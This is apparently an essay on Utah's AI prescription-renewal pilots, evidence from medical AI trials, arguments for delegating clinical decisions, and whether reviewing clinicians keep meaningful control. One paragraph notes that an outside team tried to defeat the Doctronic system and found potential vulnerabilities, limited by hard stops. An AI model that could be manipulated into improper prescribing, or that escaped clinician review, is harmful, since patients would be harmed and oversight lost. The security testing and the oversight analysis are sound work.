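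When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The denominator must be the 720 recommended renewals. It cannot be all 1,000 requests, because adding the 87 overcautious escalations to the 720 recommendations gives only 807 possible approvals. It is also unlikely to be the 65 disputed cases, since the first physician had not approved any of those. Ninety-seven percent of 720 is about 698, which means that the second physician approved about 43 of the 65 disputed renewals and neither physician approved the other 22 or so. This fits the state's remark, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, that the second physician disagreed with the request for more information "in most cases".

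If the second physicians were right, the software wrongly passed 22 of 215 requests that needed a closer look, about one in ten. But the procedure could only raise the approval rate. Nobody reported a second review of the 655 recommendations that the first physician accepted, and a second physician might have questioned some of those too.

The State of Utah reported in slides for the medical board that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another. Testing that properly would require two physicians to judge the same random sample of requests independently, because second opinions on disputed cases alone cannot establish it. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

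Agreement rates also leave out much that matters to patients. The physicians judged the requests on the information the software had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new medicine, the software and the physicians could make the same mistake. Two clinicians can also agree to continue a drug when a better one is available. Agreement rates do not show whether patients took their medicine more regularly or stayed healthier. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Most of the measures that could provide this evidence come in later phases.

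The results may also no longer apply if Doctronic changes the system. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce the 87 overcautious escalations, but might also increase the 65 recommendations that physicians questioned. According to the state's data sheet, overcaution was welcome in a new system and the office was not rushing to reduce it.

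### What a review of 250 cases can show

Suppose 250 patients pass through the system and none suffers serious harm. If the true chance of serious harm is p for each patient, the chance of seeing none in 250 patients is (1 − p)^250, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. At any higher rate, at least one of the 250 patients would suffer serious harm more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 1.2% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

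Seeing no serious harms in 250 patients is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per 1,000, which would be unacceptable in a service that renews blood-pressure tablets. If none of the 1,000 patients in Phase Two were seriously harmed either, the upper bound would fall to 2.4 per 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no serious harms.

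The calculation assumes that one patient's outcome does not affect another's, and that later patients and their drugs resemble the first 250. It also assumes that nobody changes the software and that somebody notices every serious harm. The last assumption is doubtful because a wrongly renewed drug may cause harm after the review is over, and the office relies on Doctronic and the public to report it. Neither had reported a serious incident when the office published its status report.

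A more basic problem with Phase One is that if the software recommends a dangerous renewal and the physician stops it, the case counts as safe because no one is harmed. The bound therefore applies to the software and the physician together. Predicting what would happen without prior approval requires counting the recommendations that would have caused serious harm if they had gone through. The closest available evidence is Doctronic's own analysis of cases in which its software and physicians disagreed, none of which Doctronic rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Even with that count, 250 patients with one request each would yield only about 180 recommended renewals, because the software escalates the rest, and the bound for those 180 is 1.7%.

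Attempts to mislead the software are a separate problem because ordinary patients may rarely make them. An outside team tried to defeat the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users, and that hard stops prevented the software from prescribing controlled drugs.

### Nolla and the first prescription

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will draft pelvic-floor exercise plans for physical therapists to review. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic because its app may issue a patient's first prescription as well as renewals.

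The Nolla app treats mild to moderate acne in adults. Patients photograph their faces from five angles and answer questions about their health. The software scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and prepares a prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of review. A physician checks each prescription for the first 100 patients before the pharmacy receives it. The app then sends prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews those for the next 400 patients weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. At every stage, each prescription carries a clinician's name.

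When a patient renews a prescription, a clinician has already diagnosed the condition and chosen the drug and dose, and the patient has usually taken the drug for some time without serious trouble. For a first prescription, the software has to make those decisions itself. It must distinguish acne from similar conditions such as rosacea, and find out whether the patient is pregnant, because doctors avoid some acne drugs in pregnancy. If it misdiagnoses the patient, later renewals will repeat the mistake.

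Even so, a first prescription for acne cream may be safer than a renewal of apixaban. The most likely side effects of Nolla's drugs are redness, dryness and peeling, and the patient can stop using the cream. Utah seems to have chosen a harder task in which mistakes do less harm, which is a sensible way to test a system that makes diagnoses. Good results with acne would not show that an app is ready to start patients on heart drugs.

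Nolla's contract also sets pass marks, which Doctronic's lacks. According to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians before it can advance. It must also miss no "hard stops", cases in which the patient should not have the drug or needs a physician at once.

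These conditions are useful, but 100 patients is a small sample to apply them to. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 89%. If only ten of the patients had a hard stop, the software could catch all ten and still miss as many as a quarter of such cases in wider use.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the system was live. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment to check for side effects, interactions, and whether the drug and dose are still right. Without that assessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board concluded that refills should be left to licensed practitioners.

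The state refused the next day. Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the software asks the questions the board listed, and that a physician approves every renewal in Phase One. They also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting and reminded it that its role was advisory.

The reply answers the charge that patients were receiving unsupervised renewals in April, but it does much less to justify the later phases, the ones the board had reason to worry about. Both sides agree that renewal involves a clinical assessment but disagree about whether only a licensed person can make one. Having a licensed person check each case, as happens now, cannot settle that disagreement.

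Other organisations sided with the board. The American College of Physicians wrote to it that AI should complement clinicians' judgement rather than replace it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported suspension and argued that an office with expertise in technology policy should defer to the board on medical practice. It also objected that evidence for such systems often comes from company-authored studies in different settings. Doctronic's proposal cites such a study, co-written by both of the company's co-founders, which compared the software with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters. Treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them, but urgent care involves new complaints, whereas the pilot concerns long-term medication.

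The board did win some changes. The office's May memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and screening patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each renewal. It also proposed deleting terms of service that disclaimed malpractice liability. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. Nolla met the board before receiving approval for its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

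### The case for access

The state's best argument concerns patients who cannot get a renewal at all. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, according to the office's memo, which also cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The shortage may get worse. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

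Someone in this position may run out of tablets. The memo cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Several of the drugs that worried the board's members are dangerous to stop as well as to continue. A patient who runs out of apixaban, for example, may have a stroke that the drug would have prevented.

The memo also disputes the board's account of ordinary practice. Covering clinicians often work through a queue of refill requests with little review of recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill, of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. A patient who answers Doctronic's questions may therefore receive more scrutiny than she would elsewhere. Requiring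 Doctronic to have a complete health record would hold it to a standard its human competitors do not meet, and would shut out many of the patients who have no regular doctor.

This is a serious argument, and the board's letter does not answer it. For a patient who has no physician, it is wrong to compare the AI with an attentive physician who has the full record. But the memo concedes that its comparisons are also imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Earlier test results matter most in long-term illness, and patients without a regular doctor are the least likely to have recent ones.

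The figure for deaths also covers far more than the pilot could affect. People stop taking medicines because they forget, dislike the side effects or cannot pay. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, including cost. A renewal service could prevent only some of the harm in that 30%. It could provide much of this benefit even with a physician approving each request, if the company has enough physicians to keep up.

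### Federal law and the FDA

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (July 2026) reported that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

One question is who may prescribe. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. The states decide whom to license. Utah has not licensed Doctronic's software, and the contract provides for a human to be named as the prescriber. This arrangement may satisfy the federal requirement on paper, but it is harder to defend if the named clinician has not seen the request. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible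 to prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Representative David Schweikert introduced the current version in January 2025.

The other issue is whether the software is a medical device. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians, provided they can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Software that prescribes without a clinician's prior approval does not easily fit that description. Public Citizen cites two 2026 articles for the view that autonomous prescribing systems are probably devices that need federal scrutiny: one by Sara Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and one by Michelle Mello of Stanford in *JAMA Health Forum*. If so, the FDA could require evidence of safety and effectiveness before a company marketed such a system, as it did with IDx-DR.

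This seems the stronger of the two federal objections, because it concerns what the software does rather than whose name is on the form. It also becomes stronger as the pilot advances, because Doctronic can plausibly say in Phase One that its software advises a physician, but could not say so in Phase Two. The FDA's apparent decision not to intervene leaves the legal question open, and a later administration could take a different view.

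### Could software hold a licence?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued in *Health Affairs* that AI needs a licensure framework. According to TechTarget, he believes that AI tools increasingly function like clinicians, so medicine needs common standards for deciding when they are ready to practise. He notes that standards for doctors arose to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners. Patients now face a similar problem with software because each company chooses its own tests.

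Utah's contracts already resemble a restricted licence in some ways. They limit what the software may do, require supervised practice first, and let the state withdraw permission. The state also hopes that others will recognise its validations. But a doctor's licence works partly because the person who passed the examinations is the one who goes on to practise, whereas a company can replace the model behind its product overnight. Mello warns of a related "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change an accepted system without facing the original level of scrutiny. Pavelle already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs to Doctronic's list. A licence for software would have to cover a particular version and list of drugs, and lapse when either changed materially.

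Prescribing software could also repeat a mistake across more patients than any one doctor treats. If it mishandled a drug interaction, it would make the same error for every patient who took that combination. Passing an examination would be weak protection against this unless regulators also monitored results after approval.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, opposes letting AI practise medicine on its own. HealthDay reports that he told the Los Angeles Times such systems would have to be held to very high standards, "just as humans are", and that he did not think they could meet them. That is partly a prediction about performance, which better evidence could overturn. Public Citizen's objection is harder to answer with evidence, because it holds that no software assumes a professional's ethical duties. A board can suspend a doctor who neglects her patients,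 which gives her a reason to be careful. Suspending software also protects future patients, but only the company behind it has a reason to fear the suspension.

Regulators could therefore approve software for a defined task without calling it a physician, and hold the company to conditions on testing, updates and reporting. They would still need to decide what the named prescriber's role should be. Under the Doctronic contract, the state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline a clinician who only lends a name to the renewal. A patient reading the label would reasonably assume that the clinician named there had considered her case, although nobody has exercised professional judgement over it. Who should pay or be held responsible when such a renewal injures someone is a separate question.

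## The argument that benefit to patients requires delegation

Utah's main defence of its prescribing pilot was that many patients have no other way to get a renewal. Behind it stands a more general argument, which would apply to any decision that AI makes well. It appeals to the principle of beneficence:

1. Clinicians and health systems owe patients the best care they can provide.
2. For some decisions, an AI system acting alone does better than a clinician, whether or not the clinician uses the AI.
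3. For those decisions, requiring a human to approve each output costs patients health or access to care.
4. So for those decisions, it is wrong to require human approval.

If the second and third premises hold for one kind of decision, that is enough to refute the view that a human must always approve. So someone can accept the argument without believing that AI is better than doctors at medicine in general.

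### What clinicians and health systems owe

The first premise requires the best care available, which is more than the law requires. The legal standard of care is what a reasonably competent practitioner would do. Principlists can accept the premise as a prima facie duty, which other obligations may outweigh. On that reading, the premises support only the weaker conclusion that there is a strong reason not to require approval. Anyone who still wants to require it must say what outweighs the lost benefit, perhaps fairness between patients or the need for somebody to answer for harm.

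The premise also means different things for a clinician and for a health system. A clinician owes her best to the patient in front of her, and that may well include a second look at the AI's output. A health system also owes something to people who have no appointment, and doctors cannot see those people while they are approving outputs. Arguments from access need the health system's reading of the premise, because it allows a policy under which some patients do slightly worse than they would have with a doctor's attention so that others get care at all.

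### Does AI do better alone?

Most of the early support for the second premise came from written cases and stored images. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites several such studies. A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) found that giving physicians a language model did not improve their clinical reasoning. In two other studies, doctors who used AI did worse than the AI alone, at reading chest X-rays (2023) and at diagnostic problems (2024). The argument requires comparisons of this kind because they cover the clinician, the AI and the two together.

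In April 2026, researchers in Boston published a study in *Science* that came closer to practice. According to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), they gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients at three points between triage and admission. They graded its diagnoses as better overall than those of two experienced physicians who had the same information. One patient with a blood clot in the lungs had improved and then worsened, and the medical team suspected that the patient's medication was failing. The model instead identified a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, as a possible explanation, and this proved correct.

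But the model worked from text alone, while doctors also use what they see and hear. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that it would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The study measured diagnoses, not what would have happened to patients if the model had treated them. None of the researchers thought the findings supported replacing doctors.

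Google has tested AMIE, a conversational AI system, on patients before they saw a clinician. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Each chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment and received a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Ninety-eight patients kept their appointments, and eight weeks later a panel determined the final diagnoses from their charts. AMIE's first suggestion was right in 56% of cases. The right diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and among its first seven in 90%.

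Physicians also rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against the clinicians' without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had neither a full medical record nor a physical examination, as Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) points out, which makes its performance more impressive. But the clinicians had access to AMIE's transcript and diagnoses before the visit, and 44 of the 60 who answered a survey question about them had read them. The study therefore compared AMIE alone with clinicians who often had AMIE's help, and it had no group of patients who went without AMIE.

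The largest trials come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training followed by a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult uses an OpenAI model to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but may then ignore it.

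Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool in early 2025. Physicians who read a sample of the notes, without knowing which group they came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. In a follow-up call, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

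Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). The groups had different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes to be better. A small benefit to patients therefore remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

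This trial tested decision support, so it cannot show whether the AI would have done better alone. It also illustrates how hard it is to prove the second premise with outcomes that matter to patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

A case from Penda suggests that an AI acting alone might lack the means to examine a patient, though it can prompt a clinician to do so. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. She credited AI Consult and said that on any other day she would have missed it. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

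Simulated consultations give mixed results. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE did no worse than 21 primary care physicians at managing 100 invented cases over several visits. A newer Google DeepMind system can consult by video, but experienced physicians still did better at spotting critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial that will compare the company's AI with standard practice among real patients across the United States, which should be more informative than simulations.

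None of these studies let the AI act alone. The best evidence from a system that does is still the trial of the eye-screening software IDx-DR, which compared the software with experts' gradings rather than with doctors doing the same job in the same clinics. The second premise is plausible for narrow tasks like eye screening. For open-ended diagnosis and treatment, it is a reasonable guess about future systems, but these trials do not establish it.

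### From test cases to patients

A model may answer correctly when it has the whole case but do much worse when a patient has to describe it. To test this, Bean and colleagues had three doctors write ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine themselves in these situations, and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home.

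Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming a relevant condition. The 34% figure is the accuracy of the people who consulted the chatbots, but The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* reports it as the accuracy of the chatbots.

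On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. Of the 60-percentage-point fall, about 26 points therefore came from what happened before or during the model's answer, and about 34 from what people did with that answer.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person began by leaving out information the model needed. In seven of those, the person mentioned further symptoms later. Someone with a headache may not realise that its sudden onset is the important fact. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they could get. The models also made mistakes. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

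People also misread the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One user explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

Delegation would remove some of this second problem, because an agent that issues a prescription itself does not need the patient to pick the right diagnosis from a list. But for many decisions, such as going to hospital, the patient must still understand the advice and act on it. Delegation would not help with the first problem. If the patient never mentions the sudden onset, the agent will act on incomplete information, and no clinician will be there to ask about it.

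These experiments took place in 2024, and newer models would probably do better on the medical questions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether that would help real users. Developers can also design a system to interview patients instead of waiting for them to volunteer the facts. AMIE chooses its questions based on what information is still missing, then summarises the patient's account and invites corrections. Its results in Boston suggest that this works for at least some patients. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that clinicians work out diagnoses from incomplete information every day and are still better at this than AI.

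Tests on simulated patients cannot settle the matter. When Bean's team replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. A company that has tested its product only on simulated patients therefore does not know how the product will perform with real ones.

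### What approval costs

Requiring a clinician to approve an AI's output can harm patients, because the clinician may reject a correct output or the patient may have to wait for the clinician.

Some simple algebra helps with the first. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *a* of cases. The clinician catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, but she also replaces a share *f* of the correct outputs with wrong ones. The error rate after approval is then

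*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*f*,

and approval reduces errors only if *ac* is greater than (1 − *a*)*f*. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the clinician catches half of its errors, she helps as long as she spoils fewer than about 2.6% of the correct outputs. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.5%. The better the AI, the less room there is for a reviewer to improve on it. But the formula treats all errors as equally bad, and a reviewer who stops one fatal prescription may be worth having even if she makes several trivial mistakes.

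The randomised trial in Kenya offers some evidence that clinicians discard good advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in about a fifth of cases and partly in 57%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officer's response was unjustified.

The trial does not show that patients would have been better off if the AI had acted on its own, though a defender of delegation could draw that conclusion. The experts looked only at cases in which the AI had raised a red alert, so their figures don't cover problems it missed. They also judged about 4% of the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and an AI acting alone would have carried out that advice too. The trial also did not show that patients were harmed because officers ignored the alerts.

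Clinics can also reduce this waste without removing the clinician. At the start of the earlier Penda study, officers who saw the software's red alerts left about as many unresolved as officers whose alerts were recorded but hidden from them. Penda then made the tool faster and coached the officers who used it. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% in the main study period.

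Delay gives the third premise better support, but only where clinicians are scarce or approval is slow. If approving a renewal takes two minutes, one clinician can handle about 200 in a seven-hour day, and the requirement causes little delay. In the AMIE study, by contrast, a physician sat through each conversation, an arrangement that would save no time if a clinic adopted it permanently. Clinicians can also be extremely scarce. Agweyu and colleagues give about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Where requiring approval would leave many patients untreated, reviewing decisions afterward might keep most of the access and still catch some errors, though only after they had taken effect.

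### Better than whom?

The second premise compares the AI with "a clinician", but that clinician may be a specialist nearby or one with no free appointment for months. According to The Spokesman-Review, the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky started Certuma, an AI doctor company, because he was frustrated at waiting weeks for a dermatologist. He noted that half of American counties lack a practising cardiologist. For someone with chest pain in one of those counties, it matters little whether the AI is as good as a cardiologist, because no cardiologist practises there.

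The benefit of delegation depends heavily on what it is compared with, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people each have a suspicious mole that is an early melanoma, and they want it examined. A dermatologist misses 5% of melanomas, and an AI acting alone misses 15%. During each month of waiting, the cancer spreads in three more of the original 100. A patient counts as harmed if the cancer spreads before anyone examines the mole, or if the examination misses it.

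| Arrangement | Cancer spreads during the wait | Examination misses it | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist today | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| AI alone today | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Dermatologist in six months | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| AI today, then a dermatologist at once for those it flags and in six months for the rest | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Whether relying on the same AI harms more or fewer people depends on the wait for a dermatologist. It triples the number harmed compared with seeing a dermatologist today, but cuts the number by about a third compared with a six-month wait. The two options harm the same number of people at a wait of about three and a half months.

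A straight choice between the AI and the waiting list leaves out the option in the last row, where the clinic uses the same AI to decide who goes first and everyone still sees a dermatologist. This delegates the order of the queue but not the diagnosis, and it harms about half as many people as the AI alone. The result depends on the AI not flagging so many harmless moles that the flagged patients also face a long wait. It also assumes that dermatologists are as good at spotting the melanomas the AI missed as they are at spotting others, which may be optimistic if the missed ones are harder to spot.

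A patient deciding what to do tonight should compare the AI with the care she could actually get. A government has more options, since it can train more doctors, pay them to work in rural counties, or let nurses and pharmacists do more, so it should compare delegation with the best arrangement the same money could buy in the time patients can wait. Treating the shortage of doctors as fixed makes almost any AI look good, even when the government is partly responsible for it.

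### Machines for the poor

If AI goes first to places without doctors, poorer patients may end up with machines while richer ones keep their physicians. This could happen soon. According to The Spokesman-Review, Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency responsible for Medicare and Medicaid, said in March 2026 that officials were in talks to bring AI agents to "every beneficiary" by the end of the year. He cited the shortage of rural doctors.

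It would be perverse to deny a useful AI to a county without a cardiologist because a richer county has both. This would pursue equality without helping the worse-off patients. Medicine already has tiers, as Penda's patients know, and nobody thinks Kenya should do without clinical officers until it has enough doctors.

The better version of the worry is that once software covers a county, officials may feel less pressure to recruit a doctor there, and the stopgap may become permanent. This prediction could be wrong, but it gives a reason to approve such schemes for limited periods and to keep funding the recruitment of clinicians.

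The evidence also tends to come from patients unlike the ones the access argument is about. The AMIE study admitted only people who were already patients of the clinic, had English listed as their main language, used its online portal and had a device other than a mobile phone. It excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. The Kenyan trial took place in private urban clinics with better quality control than many others. An AI might make more mistakes with patients who have no records and less practice at describing their symptoms, and those patients are also less likely to have a doctor who could correct the mistakes.

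Even the claim that AI is better than no care needs evidence. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Bad care can also falsely reassure a patient, so that she stops looking for better care. A government that wants to offer AI to people without doctors should therefore test it on them first and give them a way to reach a clinician when it fails.

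### Care beyond the decision

Some critics would reject delegation even if the AI always decided correctly. They think getting the dose right is only part of good care, which also includes one person attending to another, for example by noticing that a patient is frightened or by staying with her when a treatment fails.

Libnanews reports that one clinician in the AMIE study thought a patient might have become anxious because AMIE had listed lymphoma as a possibility. The list may have been medically sound, but a doctor might have waited to mention lymphoma until she could explain how unlikely it was and answer the patient's questions.

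Yet machines may be able to provide some of what the critics have in mind. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that patients rated AMIE highly for listening, explaining and making them feel at ease, although they worried about confidentiality and whether they could trust it. Two participants had to leave the study because they turned out to want to discuss something other than the complaint on their charts. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. These cases show why a service that deals only with the stated complaint can miss what the patient came for, but both concerns came out in a conversation with a chatbot.

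High ratings in this setting may not carry over to an AI acting alone. In a press release that TechTarget quotes, Rodman said research suggests that patients' trust in medical AI comes from their relationships with human providers. The people who chatted with AMIE knew they would soon see a clinician, and a physician spoke to them as soon as the chat ended.

The more persuasive reply is that a clinic can delegate a decision without delegating the rest of the patient's care. Processing refill requests does not involve comforting patients, and if software handled the routine ones, a doctor could spend longer with patients who need her. But this depends on how the clinic uses the time it saves. Patients lose little if the clinic delegates renewals and keeps the yearly check-up. If it drops the check-up because software now handles the renewals, they lose a chance for a doctor to notice other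 problems. The first premise would then count against delegation, because the best care the clinic could provide included that visit.

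## Whether a reviewing clinician is in control

Most plans for delegating medical decisions to AI have a clinician approve each decision or check some of them afterwards. Her control depends on whether she could notice a bad decision and change it.

The best-known account of this kind of control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. By 2015 campaigners and many governments wanted humans to keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and argued that the idea matters in health care too. They argued that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, because a person in the loop may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

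They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Correct outputs do not prove that it does. An image classifier once learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, software that renews a prescription for a patient with healthy kidneys tracks her doctor's reasons only if it would have stopped the renewal had her kidneys been failing.

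The idea comes from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their view, an agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help an injured stranger lacks control, because even reasons he accepts do not move him. A doctor who would click "approve" whatever the screen showed is in a similar position. She causes the renewal, but her medical judgement does not influence it.

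Tracing means that the system's behavior leads back to at least one designer or user who both understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A hospital could easily end up the same way, with engineers who know the software misses certain drug interactions and a doctor who signs the renewals believing it catches them.

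Neither condition requires a person to approve individual decisions. A cardiologist who understands a defibrillator and answers for its settings can control it without being there when it fires. The conditions also do not guarantee good care. A clinic that set its software to renew everything because each renewal earned a fee would still control it. And the account does not specify whose reasons the system should track, so software may be under human control through its designers while the reviewing doctor contributes nothing. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the term still has no universally accepted definition.

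### An approver and an auditor

Suppose one doctor approves 200 AI prescription renewals a day, spending about two minutes on each. Another doctor audits a random 10% of the same software's renewals at the end of each month, after the patients have received their tablets.

The first doctor can stop a renewal before it does harm. If a patient told the software about her kidney disease and the software overlooked it, the doctor may notice and refuse. If the patient never mentioned it and the doctor sees only the software's summary, the doctor will approve the request whether or not the patient's kidneys are healthy. The doctor and the software together then fail to track a fact that would be decisive for both if they had it. As for tracing, the doctor who signed can be identified, but if she spends her day reviewing summaries for two minutes each, she may never learn what errors the software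 tends to make.

The auditor has almost no control over individual renewals. Nine in ten never reach her, and she sees the rest up to a month late. But she may have some control over the service. If she finds that the software keeps renewing drugs for patients with overdue blood tests, and she can get the rule changed, later decisions will respond to her reasons. If nobody acts on her reports, she has no control over the service. She may also satisfy the tracing condition better than the approver, since she sees many cases together and has time to look up the records.

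### What effective review needs

*Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support* gives three conditions for a doctor to exercise her own judgement when using AI: enough information about the tool and its output, the competence to use them, and the freedom to depart from the recommendation. A doctor who reviews decisions all day also needs time and feedback, which makes five requirements:

- Time to consider the patient's case as well as the recommendation. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, warn that a nominal power to override is insufficient if staffing, time pressure or the design of the screen makes critical review unrealistic.
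- Independent information, such as laboratory results or a conversation with the patient, to catch facts missing from the software's summary.
- Competence in the medicine and in the tool, including the ability to recognise a patient unlike those on whom the developers tested it.
- Authority to overrule the software, without a manager treating each refusal as lost productivity.
- Feedback on errors. A doctor who never hears what happened to the patients whose renewals she approved cannot find out which approvals were mistakes.

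Utah's physicians clearly have the authority to refuse a renewal during Phase One of the Doctronic pilot. The state's published results include much less information about time and feedback.

### How many errors reach patients

The approver handles 200 renewals a day, or 4,000 in a month of twenty working days. Suppose that 2.5% of the software's decisions are wrong, which makes 100 errors a month. If the approver catches a share *c* of them, 100(1 − *c*) reach patients. If an auditor instead checks a share *s* of renewals after the fact, all 100 errors reach patients, and she later discovers 100*sc* of them. The detection rates in the table are invented.

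| Arrangement | Share of errors the reviewer catches in the cases she sees | Errors that reach patients | Found later | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every renewal by an attentive doctor | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
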